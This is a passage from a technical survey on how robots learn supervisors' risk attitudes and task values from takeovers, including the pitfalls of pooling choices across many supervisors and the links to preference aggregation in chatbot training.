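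With a noise of 5, the cautious supervisor picks the robot about 58 per cent of the time and the other supervisor does so 39 per cent of the time, so a modeller would need at least 25 such choices to tell them apart. The test also detects only some kinds of caution. Under expected utility, dividing both chances by five divides both average disutilities by five, so nobody switches. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, prospect theory predicts no switch here either.

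### Letting the learner choose the questions

In Cheng and colleagues' method, the learner scores each candidate by its regret, which is how much worse the person's choice was, by that candidate's standards, than the best one available. After each answer, a candidate's probability is proportional to

exp(−k × total regret so far),

where k sets how fast the learner draws conclusions. For the next question, the learner can take the two most probable candidates and look for the probabilities on which they disagree most.

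In simulations with 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, while deliberately chosen questions took far fewer. Identification took longer when the discount factor was also unknown. Cheng and colleagues also prove that if the costs are known, a single question with enough options can identify the risk attitude.

Their simulations were an easy test of separating costs from caution. Every candidate used the same three costs, 0, 0.5 and 1, so the learner only had to work out which outcome had which cost. In the kitchen problem, the supervisors differ in the size of a cost. The cost of the takeover is 3 per cent of the cost of a broken glass for one supervisor and 0.6 per cent for the other. The theorem covers such differences, but the simulations did not test them. The simulated people also never made mistakes.

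Liu and colleagues let the person make mistakes when answering two-way questions, as long as she picks the option she prefers more than half the time. In the setting they recommend, the learner multiplies the probability of every candidate that agrees with her answer by 0.55 and of every other candidate by 0.45, then rescales. If two candidates start out equally likely, the learner needs about 18 questions on which they disagree to make the right one 95 per cent probable when she picks her preferred option nine times in ten, and about 74 when she does so six times in ten.

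They prove that the method converges exponentially. With N candidates, the probability of the true one after m questions falls short of 1 by at most

(N − 1) × exp(−cm + 2κ√(2ma)).

Here κ is the learning rate, 0.2 in their simulations, and a grows slowly, with the logarithm of m. The constant c is

c = (2P − 1) × κ × 2ε / (N(N − 1)),

where P is the lowest probability with which the person picks what she prefers, and ε is the share of rounds in which the learner compares a random pair of candidates instead of the two leaders.

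The guarantee is very weak in practice. For the 19 candidates in the simulations, with ε = 0.01 and P = 0.9, c is about 0.000009. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is uninformative until the learner has asked roughly 200 billion questions. About 100 were enough in the simulations. The gap arises because most of the progress came from questions aimed at the two leading candidates, and the proof does not count their contribution.

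A bigger limitation for supervision is that Liu and colleagues treat the losses as known. Their simulated investors choose between assets, whose losses are in money. They tested a case where the true risk attitude was missing from the candidates, and the learner became nearly certain of a similar one. In the kitchen, it would do more harm if the candidates left out the true value of the glass. If they all set it at 100 but a risk-neutral supervisor valued it at 500, her choices on ordinary carries would move the learner towards α = 0.2, and each further answer would increase its confidence in that wrong estimate.

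*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a learner that chooses events instead of questions. It builds on the pruning method, where many cuts to the risk envelope are redundant because they run in nearly the same direction as earlier ones. The direction of a cut depends on the costs of the possible outcomes, so the learner can roughly predict it before the person acts. It then favours events likely to produce cuts in new directions. In one simulated example with three possible events, it chose them with probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.17, and the next demonstration removed a part of the envelope that the passive method had still not explored 40 steps later.

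In 30 runs on each of six simulated systems, the active method made accurate predictions sooner and varied less between runs. The evidence from people is more limited. Participants in a driving simulator followed a car that kept its speed, accelerated or braked. Chen and colleagues did not compare the active and passive versions directly, because drivers changed their style between sessions. Instead, they looked back at the most informative moment in one drive and found that their scheme would have favoured acceleration, with a probability of 0.42.

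Like Majumdar and colleagues' original method, the driving study does follow the order that separation requires, recovering the cost weights before the envelope.

Choosing which events to stage may also change how the supervisor sees the robot. If the robot stages more near-drops because they are informative, the supervisor will reasonably conclude that it has become clumsier. Chen and colleagues assume a fixed envelope but acknowledge that people adapt. Questions about stated probabilities avoid this problem, though they are less like supervision.

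### Fitting preferences and attitude together

Tung and colleagues tested whether a learner could fit risk attitude and task preferences together, without the special questions. They simulated each action of a robot moving among pedestrians 50 times and recorded five features, including progress towards the goal, distance from people and collisions. Simulated users then compared pairs of actions, and two learners tried to recover the weights these users placed on the features. One learner assumed risk neutrality, meaning expected utility with no curvature, while the other fitted the weights and the parameters of CPT together.

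When users followed CPT, the CPT learner chose actions in new scenes with substantially lower regret than the simpler learner. When users were risk-neutral, it had higher regret because its extra parameters made it slower to learn. If the user's type is unknown, the robot should therefore fit both models and compare them on held-out choices.

The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the CPT learner separated the weights from the attitude. Tung and colleagues measured regret, which can be low even for a wrong combination of weights and attitude if its errors cancel in the scenes tested. They did not report how close the fitted weights or CPT parameters came to the true ones. The learner and the simulated users also used the same full distribution of outcomes for each action, whereas a real user who watched a few clips might estimate the odds quite differently. Tung and colleagues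 left tests with human subjects to future work.

### Evidence from insurance

*The Nature of Risk Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2013) separates two kinds of risk attitude using the deductibles that 4,170 American households chose for their car and home insurance. A deductible is the part of each claim that the household pays itself, and a lower one means a higher premium. The contract states the losses in money, so researchers don't have to infer how bad they are. They still have to determine whether a household dislikes large losses disproportionately, which is curvature in its utility, or gives too much weight to the chance of a claim.

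Choices from a menu of deductibles can distinguish overweighted probabilities from curved disutility. Take a household with a 5 per cent chance of a claim. If it overweights that chance but has linear disutility, it will pay exactly twice as much to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500 as from $500 to $250, because the first reduction saves twice as much on a claim. If it uses true probabilities and has exponential disutility with k = 0.002, it will pay about $97 for the first reduction and $25 for the second, nearly four times as much. Differences in premiums and claim rates between households give many such comparisons.

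Barseghyan and colleagues found that probability distortion played a large part. Households behaved as if a 2 per cent chance of a claim was about 8 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance about 16 per cent. CVaR fits this poorly, since raising 2 per cent to 8 requires an α of 0.25 and raising 10 per cent to 16 requires an α of about 0.6. The pattern is closer to CPT's weighting function, which exaggerates small chances most.

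The study could not distinguish households that knew the odds of a claim and overweighted them from households that overestimated those odds. In a supervisor, this is the difference between caution and pessimism, and no number of choices about losses alone can show which is present.

### Several people who want the same thing

A learner can sometimes observe several people who share the same preferences. Cao and colleagues' result about two discount factors or two environments also applies to two people with the same reward. This is because their rewards must agree for every action in every situation, which gives S × A equations if there are S situations and A actions. These equations constrain 2S free numbers, since each person's behaviour leaves one free number per situation. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and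 colleagues, 2022) turned this into an exact test. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if the equations leave just one free number.

Both results assume that everyone is risk-neutral apart from noise and that the learner knows how people's discounting or environments differ. Nobody seems to have extended them to people who share a reward but differ in risk attitude. Lazzati and Metelli consider several environments, but with only one utility curve.

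The glass example shows what such an extension could offer. Suppose two supervisors value the glass equally, both count a takeover as 3, and both use CVaR, each with her own α. One prefers to take over once the drop probability exceeds 0.03, and the other once it exceeds 0.006. The value of the glass divided by α is then 100 for the first supervisor and 500 for the second. These two equations have three unknowns, so they don't determine the value, but they do limit it. Because α cannot exceed 1, the glass is worth at most 100 to both supervisors, and the second supervisor's α is at most 0.2, so she must be cautious. The least cautious person in a group thus sets an upper bound on the shared value, and the value equals that bound if she is risk-neutral.

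This works only if the learner knows who made each choice and is right to assume that both supervisors value the glass equally. If their choices differ only because the second supervisor owns the glass, the conclusion is wrong.

### A study in the kitchen

A study of takeovers could combine these ideas. The table gives the predicted answers of the four supervisors whose ordinary records are identical.

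| Part of the study | Cautious | Values the glass more | Pessimistic | Finds takeovers easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay she would give up to keep the glass | €100 | €500 | €100 | €100 |
| Pay she would give up to avoid the effort of a takeover | €3 | €3 | €3 | €0.60 |
| Her estimate of a 2% chance of a drop | 2% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Most she would give up to avoid a 30% chance of a drop | €100 | €150 | €100 | €30 |
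| How often she picks the robot over the cards | 58% | 39% | 39% | 39% |

The first two rows involve only guaranteed losses and determine her task preferences. The third measures her beliefs. If all three match the robot's numbers and she still takes over at a drop probability of 0.02, caution is the most likely remaining explanation. The cards check this without relying on what she said about prices or probabilities.

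Asking for a percentage is the simplest way to measure belief, but people may act on a different number from the one they report. To check, we can offer the supervisor a choice between winning €10 if the robot drops the glass and winning €10 if a wheel with a known chance lands on red. Both bets have the same two possible outcomes, so she should pick whichever event she thinks is likelier, however cautious she is. This is why such questions can't measure her risk attitude, but it makes them useful for measuring belief. The pessimist would be indifferent between betting on the robot dropping the glass and betting on a wheel with a 10 per cent chance of red.

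If the supervisor dislikes vague odds, she would favour the wheel because its odds are known, and this would distort the result of the bet. The researchers can check for this by adding a bet that the glass survives. Suppose she values a bet on a drop the same as a wheel with a 2 per cent chance of winning, and a bet on safe arrival the same as a wheel with a 95 per cent chance. These add up to only 97 per cent, and the missing 3 per cent suggests ambiguity aversion. The bets should concern recorded carries whose endings she has not seen, so that she has no reason to hope for an accident she is supposed to prevent.

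The fourth row comes from varying the drop probability from below α to above it. As the probability rises from zero, the amount the cautious supervisor would give up to avoid the risk rises by €5 per percentage point until it reaches €100 at 20 per cent, then stays there. The probability at which the curve bends is her α. If she follows CPT instead, the amount rises steeply at first and then more slowly, with no sharp bend. The pessimist's curve bends in the same place as the cautious supervisor's, so the study still needs the questions about belief to tell them apart.

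Two further changes would allow the rest of the model to be estimated. Charging a fee for each takeover would show how noisy the supervisor's choices are. At a drop probability of 0.02, the cautious supervisor takes over 92 per cent of the time with no fee, 66 per cent with a fee of €5 and 27 per cent with a fee of €10. If her choices were less noisy, this fall would happen over a narrower range of fees. Putting two glasses on the tray, so that they break together, would measure curvature. Under CVaR or CPT, the second glass exactly doubles the certain loss she finds as bad as the robot's course. Under exponential disutility with k = 0.01, it raises that loss from 3.4 to 12.

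Some of these observations are hard to stage. To present a 30 per cent risk honestly, the robot has to drop three glasses in ten. Researchers could use cheap cups, since CVaR and CPT both weight a probability the same way whatever is at stake. But this reasoning does not extend to expected utility, and people's caution in one task often doesn't carry over to another. When the risk is to patients or pedestrians, researchers cannot stage either the high probabilities or the certain losses.

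Low drop probabilities are safe but hard to establish. Measuring a natural drop rate of 0.004 to within 0.001 takes about 4,000 carries. It would be easier to program the robot to let go at random with probability 0.004 on each carry, and to tell the supervisor that probability. She would then know the odds, which she rarely does in real supervision.

Experimenters often save money by making only one randomly chosen decision per session count, but here that could hide the effect they are looking for. Suppose one choice in 50 counts and the supervisor judges the session as a whole. A takeover then becomes a 2 per cent chance of losing 3, with a CVaR of 0.3 at α = 0.2. The robot's course becomes a 0.04 per cent chance of losing 100, with a CVaR of 0.2. She would then prefer the robot's course, just as a risk-neutral supervisor would. The key choices should therefore all count.

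A simulator removes the danger, but breaking a simulated glass doesn't matter to the supervisor unless it reduces her pay. If it does, the researchers know the value of the glass because they set it. They could then isolate her attitude to losing money, as in the insurance study, but they wouldn't learn how much she cares about her own glasses.

The price questions also give her time to think, while a takeover may not. If she seems more cautious in takeovers than in her answers, time pressure may be the reason. Repeating some of the risky choices under a two-second limit would help show how much of the difference comes from time pressure.

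## What does a learner infer when takeovers by many supervisors are pooled?

Few robots outside the home have only one supervisor. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots that share one policy. Operators took over from several robots, and their corrections went into one training set for the initial policy. Each frame is flagged to show whether a person or the policy was in control, but such a flag doesn't identify the person. A learner that treats such data as coming from one supervisor will mistake disagreement between people for inconsistency in a single person.

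### Disagreement looks like noise

The value gap g is the average loss that a takeover would avoid, before counting the effort. Under the takeover rule used so far, a supervisor with threshold θ and choice noise σ takes over with probability Φ((g − θ)/σ). That is, she takes over when θ minus a normal random error with standard deviation σ is below g.

Now suppose that thresholds vary between supervisors, normally, with average m and standard deviation τ, and that a randomly chosen supervisor watches each carry. The threshold and the error are independent, so their variances add up, and the pooled probability of a takeover is

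Φ((g − m) / √(σ² + τ²)).

The same formula describes a single supervisor with threshold m and noise √(σ² + τ²). The learner therefore cannot tell a group that disagrees from one erratic person, however many takeovers it sees, unless it also has σ or a record of who made each choice.

Differences in risk attitude alone can cause this. Suppose two supervisors both value the glass at 100 and count a takeover as a loss of 3. One is risk-neutral, so her threshold is an average loss of 3. The other uses CVaR at α = 1/3 and counts the risk at three times its average, so her threshold is an average loss of 1. Both choose with a noise of 1 on this scale.

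| Chance of a drop | Value gap | Cautious supervisor | Risk-neutral supervisor | Pooled | One person, threshold 2, noise 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3% | 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 4% | 4 | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last two columns differ slightly because two thresholds do not form a normal distribution, but a modeller would need well over a thousand carries at a gap of 1 to detect the difference. Thresholds of 1 and 9 would be easier to detect, because the pooled rate would stay close to a half at every gap between 3 and 7.

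The imaginary person in the last column does not represent either supervisor well. At a gap of 2, her takeover rate is 50 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the cautious supervisor and 16 per cent for the risk-neutral one.

Models that fix the noise in advance, such as MILE, cannot fit disagreement between supervisors by increasing the noise, so the values they infer shrink instead. If the noise is fixed at 1 and the group has an average threshold of 2 with τ = 1, the best-fitting model has a value of 71 for the glass and a threshold of 1.4. The inferred value is the true value multiplied by σ/√(σ² + τ²). If τ were 3, the inferred value would be only 32, although everyone in the group values the glass at 100.

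The smaller value matters when the robot compares the glass with a penalty it knows from another source. Suppose the drop probability is 0.03, and carrying the glass slowly would avoid the risk but incur a penalty of 2.5. Both supervisors would want the robot to slow down, since even the risk-neutral one values the risk at 3. The robot values it at 2.1, which is less than the penalty, so it keeps its speed.

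Disagreement can also change how the learner ranks objects. If everyone has the same threshold for plates, which are worth 80, the learner infers that value correctly. It would then save a plate rather than a glass only because people disagree about when to rescue glasses.

The distortion grows if the risk builds up during a carry. Suppose the gap rises from 0 to 2 to 4, and the supervisor decides again at each value. Cautious supervisors have usually taken over before the gap reaches 4, so most of the people still watching at that point are risk-neutral. Among carries that the robot still controls, the pooled takeover rates are 0.08, 0.47 and 0.86. These rates resemble those of one person with a threshold of about 2.2 and noise of 1.6, who is more tolerant and more erratic than the person in the table.

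### Most corrections come from the most cautious

Some learners copy what people do while in control, without modelling the decision to take over. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) trains household robots over several rounds, using only demonstrations and the frames in which an operator was in control. The fleet's operators supplied training data in much the same way.

In the glass example, this gives the two supervisors very unequal influence. At a gap of 0, the cautious supervisor makes about 99 per cent of the takeovers. Her share falls to 84 per cent at a gap of 2 and 54 per cent at a gap of 4.

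Her influence therefore grows as the robot improves. If gaps of 0, 2 and 4 are equally common, she makes 67 per cent of takeovers. If the robot improves so that 80 per cent of carries have a gap of 0, 15 per cent a gap of 2 and 5 per cent a gap of 4, her share rises to 82 per cent.

The robot copies how the supervisor who takes over sooner carries a glass when little is wrong. It does not copy her threshold for taking over, because it never learns when to take over. If she walks slowly and her colleague walks briskly, the robot will learn to walk slowly in safe situations, except where the original demonstrations show something else.

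Training on every frame would reduce this imbalance, but it would also teach the robot to repeat its own mistakes. Ai and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks. In the first, the robot had to open a fridge and pick up a radio. After four rounds, it succeeded 88 per cent of the time when it learned from everything and 90 per cent when it learned only from demonstrations and takeovers. On the second task, which involved strawberries, the figures were 11 and 93 per cent.

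A common way of cleaning data could make the imbalance worse. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, each training step leaves out the corrections that the current policy predicts worst, even though a bad prediction doesn't prove the operator was wrong. If most corrections come from cautious operators, the policy will predict a bolder operator's corrections less well, and the filter may remove them.

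A learner that relies on the moments without a takeover has the opposite bias. If the risk-neutral supervisor doesn't take over during a single carry with a drop probability of 0.02, the pruning method of Singh and colleagues would permanently rule out an α of one third, which is the cautious supervisor's actual value.

### Watching together and averaging opinions

If several people watch the same robot and any of them can stop it, the person with the lowest threshold determines when it stops. At a gap of 2, at least one of the two supervisors takes over 87 per cent of the time, barely more often than the cautious one would alone. Without noise, a group whose members use CVaR behaves exactly like the member with the lowest α.

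Noise makes a group look more cautious than any of its members. Suppose ten risk-neutral supervisors watch one robot, each with a threshold of 3 and a noise of 1. If they make their errors independently and nobody waits for a colleague to act, then at a gap of 2 at least one of them takes over 82 per cent of the time. A learner that assumed a single supervisor might conclude that she was cautious, when the rate is high because any of ten people could take over by mistake.

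A modeller who knows each person's valuation can average the valuations instead of pooling the choices. An average of CVaRs, known as a spectral risk measure, is coherent, so a robot can plan with it. For the glass, the cautious supervisor values the risk at three times its average loss and the risk-neutral one values it at the average loss, so their averaged valuation is twice the average loss. This valuation favours a takeover once the average loss exceeds 1.5, whereas pooling their choices gave a threshold of 2.

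Pooled choices may not correspond to any risk measure. Suppose three supervisors with different values of α compare three courses the robot could take. The table shows the loss each supervisor assigns to each course.

| Course | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: an even chance of losing 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8.3 |
| B: lose 5, or 12 one time in ten | 12 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
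| C: lose 15 with probability 0.1, 5 with probability 0.4, otherwise nothing | 15 | 7 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

Two of the three supervisors prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each supervisor ranks the courses by giving each one a number, but no single set of numbers can reproduce this cycle of majority preferences. Averaging the supervisors' valuations avoids the cycle and gives B the highest value. A learner that sees only takeovers would never detect the cycle, because a supervisor chooses only between the robot's current course and her own.

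### Preference learning as a vote

Researchers who train chatbots face a similar problem because they fit one reward to comparisons from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what this reward represents when the choices depend on what they call hidden context, which is information the learner cannot observe, such as who made each choice.

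The standard method provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the other options. The proof assumes a finite list of options, unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a Boltzmann model with a separate score for each option. When the model fits best, each option's predicted rate of winning must match its observed rate, apart from a small correction if the learner penalises large scores. An option that wins more often therefore gets a higher score.

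In the table above, each course wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other. All three have the same Borda count, so the learner would be indifferent between them.

Borda count also largely ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose a robot carries hot oil past a doorway. Four supervisors count the risk as 2, and a fifth, whose toddler plays there, counts it as 40. The average is 9.6, far more than the burden of a takeover, which is 3. But if their choices contain no noise, only the parent takes over, so a learner that pools the choices concludes that the robot's course is better than a takeover, and it would conclude the same if the parent counted the risk as 4,000.

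Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning avoids the problem and ranks options by their average value when people's deviations from that average are independent across options and have the same well-behaved distribution for each. Differences in risk attitude don't meet this condition, because supervisors with different values of α disagree more about a rare disaster than about a certain scratch. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

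In takeover data, one of the two options is always a takeover, so the pairs are not random. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) cover uneven sampling by defining the Borda count relative to how often each option appears in the comparisons. If every robot course is compared only with a takeover, its Borda count is the share of supervisors who don't take over. A learner with a separate score for each course would rank the courses by that share.

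Most takeover models do not give each course a separate score. MILE, for example, ties the values of different situations together through one policy, so the theorem does not exactly describe what it learns. The theorem also doesn't apply when several people watch one robot, or when supervisors are not assigned at random. If the most cautious supervisor always works nights, the learner may conclude that the robot is more dangerous in the dark.

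### How much do operators differ?

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some background in robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Each person watched the same four recordings, in which the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. They could step in once per recording by setting a new destination.

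Novices stepped in earlier than the other two groups, but expertise accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in timing, compared with 30 per cent for the choice of recording. Most of the rest was variation between people of similar expertise or within the same person, which the analysis does not separate. The analysis also treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the evidence for a difference between groups is weaker than the reported significance suggests.

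The participants' explanations suggest that novices intervened early because their beliefs about the robot differed from those of experienced operators, although the interventions look like caution and Jiang and colleagues call the novices' approach more conservative. Novices reacted when the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experienced operators knew that it often freed itself, and gave it time to do so.

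Novices stepped in early, but the robot did not explore significantly more of the tunnels after their interventions than it did with no help. The other two groups improved on the robot's unaided performance. Among the 19 people who rated their confidence, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10 and experts 6.8. A robot that learned only from takeovers in mild situations would therefore learn mostly from the least skilled people in this study, and their confidence ratings would not identify them as less skilled.

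Ai and colleagues compared three operators with different amounts of experience. Each supervised a robot arm as it hung mugs on a rack for three rounds of 25 attempts, and the arm was retrained between rounds. The table shows the share of time each operator had been in control since the start.

| Operator | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 14.7% |

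In the first round, the second operator was in control for about twice as long as the others. This operator may have had a lower threshold for taking over, or may have been slower, because the share measures time in control and not the number of takeovers. Someone who needs twice as long to hang a mug has roughly twice the share with the same threshold.

The later rounds make a fixed difference in caution between operators less plausible. If all rounds lasted equally long, the operators' intervention shares averaged about 10, 13 and 14 per cent in rounds two and three. The second operator, who had intervened most, intervened slightly less than the third in these rounds. Each operator's corrections had trained a separate version of the robot, so the operators were no longer supervising the same one.

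Trust and workload can also make people with the same risk attitude take over differently. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) found that takeovers were easier to predict when the model let a driver's belief in the car change with her trust in it. *When Context Dominates* (2026) varies the hazard and the driver's mental workload, and models how they affect the length of a takeover and how hard the driver brakes. An operator who watches three robots at once may take over late from all of them, even if she is more cautious than her colleagues.

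These studies show that operators differ enough for pooling to matter. None of them measured risk attitude, so they don't show how much of the difference is due to caution.

### Keeping supervisors apart

The simplest remedy is to record which supervisor made each choice. An anonymous code is enough, because the learner only needs to know which choices came from the same person. In the glass example, suppose the same person watches two carries at a gap of 2. One erratic person with a threshold of 2 would take over both times in 25 per cent of such pairs. With the two real supervisors, the figure is 37 per cent, because the cautious one usually takes over twice and the risk-neutral one usually not at all.

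If takeovers are labelled by supervisor, each person must supply enough data to estimate her own threshold. If the noise is 1 and the carries are close to the point where she would switch, 25 carries determine her threshold to within about 0.5 in either direction. An employer could also use the labels to see who interrupts the robots most, and supervisors who know this may start to wait longer before taking over.

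A hierarchical model needs less data from each person. It gives everyone a separate threshold but assumes that the thresholds come from a common distribution, which it estimates at the same time. Each person's estimated threshold then falls between the value her own record suggests and the group average. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) similarly uses a hierarchical Boltzmann model to smooth clinicians' answers to questions about mental healthcare while keeping the differences between clinicians.

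Suppose thresholds in a group average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a new supervisor's first five carries suggest a threshold of 0. The model would give her own record about three quarters of the weight and estimate her threshold at 0.5. This is sensible if those five carries were unusual for her. If she is that cautious, the robot will take too many risks with her until she has supplied more data. The model moves its estimates furthest toward the group average for unusual people, whom a pooled model already serves worst.

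Labels also work better if supervisors take turns with the same robots. If each supervisor always watches her own robot, a low threshold for taking over and a clumsy robot produce the same record. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by showing everyone the same recordings. A person's threshold still reflects her beliefs and effort as well as her risk attitude. But when labels show who made each choice, differences between people can help the learner identify a value they share.

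*Q-OIL* instead fits one progress threshold to all eight participants, so that the rule carries over to new tasks. If the participants' thresholds differed, the rule would represent the difference as randomness in when people take over.

A learner without labels can try to find hidden groups. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, learn a set of rewards or policies instead of one. The method starts with many random candidates and puts the observed choices in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first choice, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any choice that would eliminate every remaining candidate. Each new order can favour a different candidate. After many rounds of selection and small random changes, the surviving candidates should include at least one suited to each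 group.

Suppose the first choice in the order is made at a gap of 2. If it is a takeover, only candidates with a threshold below 2 remain. If it is a carry that the supervisor left alone, only those with a threshold above 2 remain. But the supporting theorem assumes choices without noise, and the risk-neutral supervisor takes over 16 per cent of the time at this gap. A learner using this method could therefore mistake her slips for the wishes of a cautious group.

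*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a more basic limit. No finite number of two-way comparisons from a mixed group can identify the hidden types; identifying them requires people to rank at least three options. A takeover is a two-way choice. A supervisor might instead rank letting the robot continue, telling it to slow down, and taking over, but she would rarely have time in an emergency.

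Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that detects disagreement without sorting people into groups. It learns an average and a variance for each option, and predicts that people prefer option a to option b with probability

Φ((average of a − average of b) / √(variance of a + variance of b)).

This has the same form as the pooling formula and the same weakness, because the variance includes each person's own noise as well as differences between people. It can still be a useful warning. In their test on chatbot answers, half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. The model attributed 47 per cent of the variation in value to hidden context when trained on the combined data, compared with 11 and 23 per cent when trained on each half alone.

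A separate distribution for each option also omits who is affected. Suppose half the supervisors dislike it when the robot hurries past the rug, and half dislike it when the robot holds the glass by the rim. A robot that does both annoys half the group twice if these are the same people, and everyone once if they are different people. The distributions for the two actions are identical in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues give a similar example, and this problem is their main reason for learning a complete reward for each group.

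Some methods for mixed groups of supervisors address a different problem, which is that people may choose different actions in the same situation. In *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023), two people taught four robot arms to push a cube around an obstacle. When both routes were equally long, one person pushed the cube clockwise and the other anticlockwise. A robot that averaged their actions would push the cube straight at the obstacle. IIFL instead learns a score for every possible action, so both routes can score well. It reached the goal about 36 times per trial, compared with 7 for a similar method that predicts a single action.

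IIFL handles supervisors who act in different ways, but not supervisors with different thresholds for taking over. The robot decides when it needs help by measuring how much two models trained on the same data disagree. A supervisor's caution therefore doesn't affect which situations enter the record, which removes the bias towards cautious people. But the record doesn't show how much risk anyone would accept, and the robot has to recognise danger by itself. Training also takes 18 times as much computation as with an ordinary network, and choosing an action takes 82 times as much.

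Learning several ways to act can cause a new problem. If the robot learns that one supervisor carries glasses slowly and the other briskly, it may pick a style at random for each carry. It would then sometimes carry glasses briskly for the cautious supervisor.

### Whose caution should a shared robot follow?

If the robot knows who is watching, it can adapt to that person. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest choosing a policy from the learned set after seeing a few of a new user's choices. This isn't enough when several people share a kitchen, or when the person at risk is a visitor who has never supervised the robot.

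A shared policy then has to favour some supervisors over others. Suppose three risk-neutral supervisors and one with α = 1/3 share a robot that drops glasses 2 per cent of the time, and it can avoid the risk by carrying them slowly, at a penalty of 2.5. The risk-neutral supervisors value the risk at 2 and want the robot to keep its speed, while the cautious one values it at 6 and wants the robot to slow down. A vote would keep the robot at speed by three to one, but averaging the valuations gives 3, which is more than the penalty, so the robot would slow down. With nine risk-neutral supervisors instead of three, the average falls to 2.4, and the robot would keep its speed under either method. If it always followed the most cautious supervisor, it would slow down in both cases.

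Averaging gives weight to strong concerns, but it assumes that a loss of 6 to one person is comparable to a loss of 6 to another. If losses are measured in money, a wealthy supervisor may care less about each euro. Voting avoids that assumption, but it can ignore a strong concern that few supervisors share, such as the parent's worry about hot oil.

Following the most cautious person is easiest to defend when a mistake could injure someone and slowing down does little harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried a similar rule on chatbots, ranking each answer by the bottom 1 per cent of its range of values. In one version of their model, this reduced how often the model preferred a harmful answer from 32 to 13 per cent, without making it less accurate at judging helpfulness. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In a warehouse, one very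 anxious operator could slow down every robot.

The choice of rule can also change how supervisors behave. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences, and pooling takeovers creates a similar incentive. Suppose two supervisors with thresholds of 1 and 3 know that the robot will adopt their average. The more cautious supervisor could bring the average down to 1 by acting as if her threshold were −1, which means taking over even when she expects the robot to do slightly better than she would. The other supervisor could respond by leaving the robot alone when she would rather step in, and then neither supervisor's takeovers would reflect her actual threshold.
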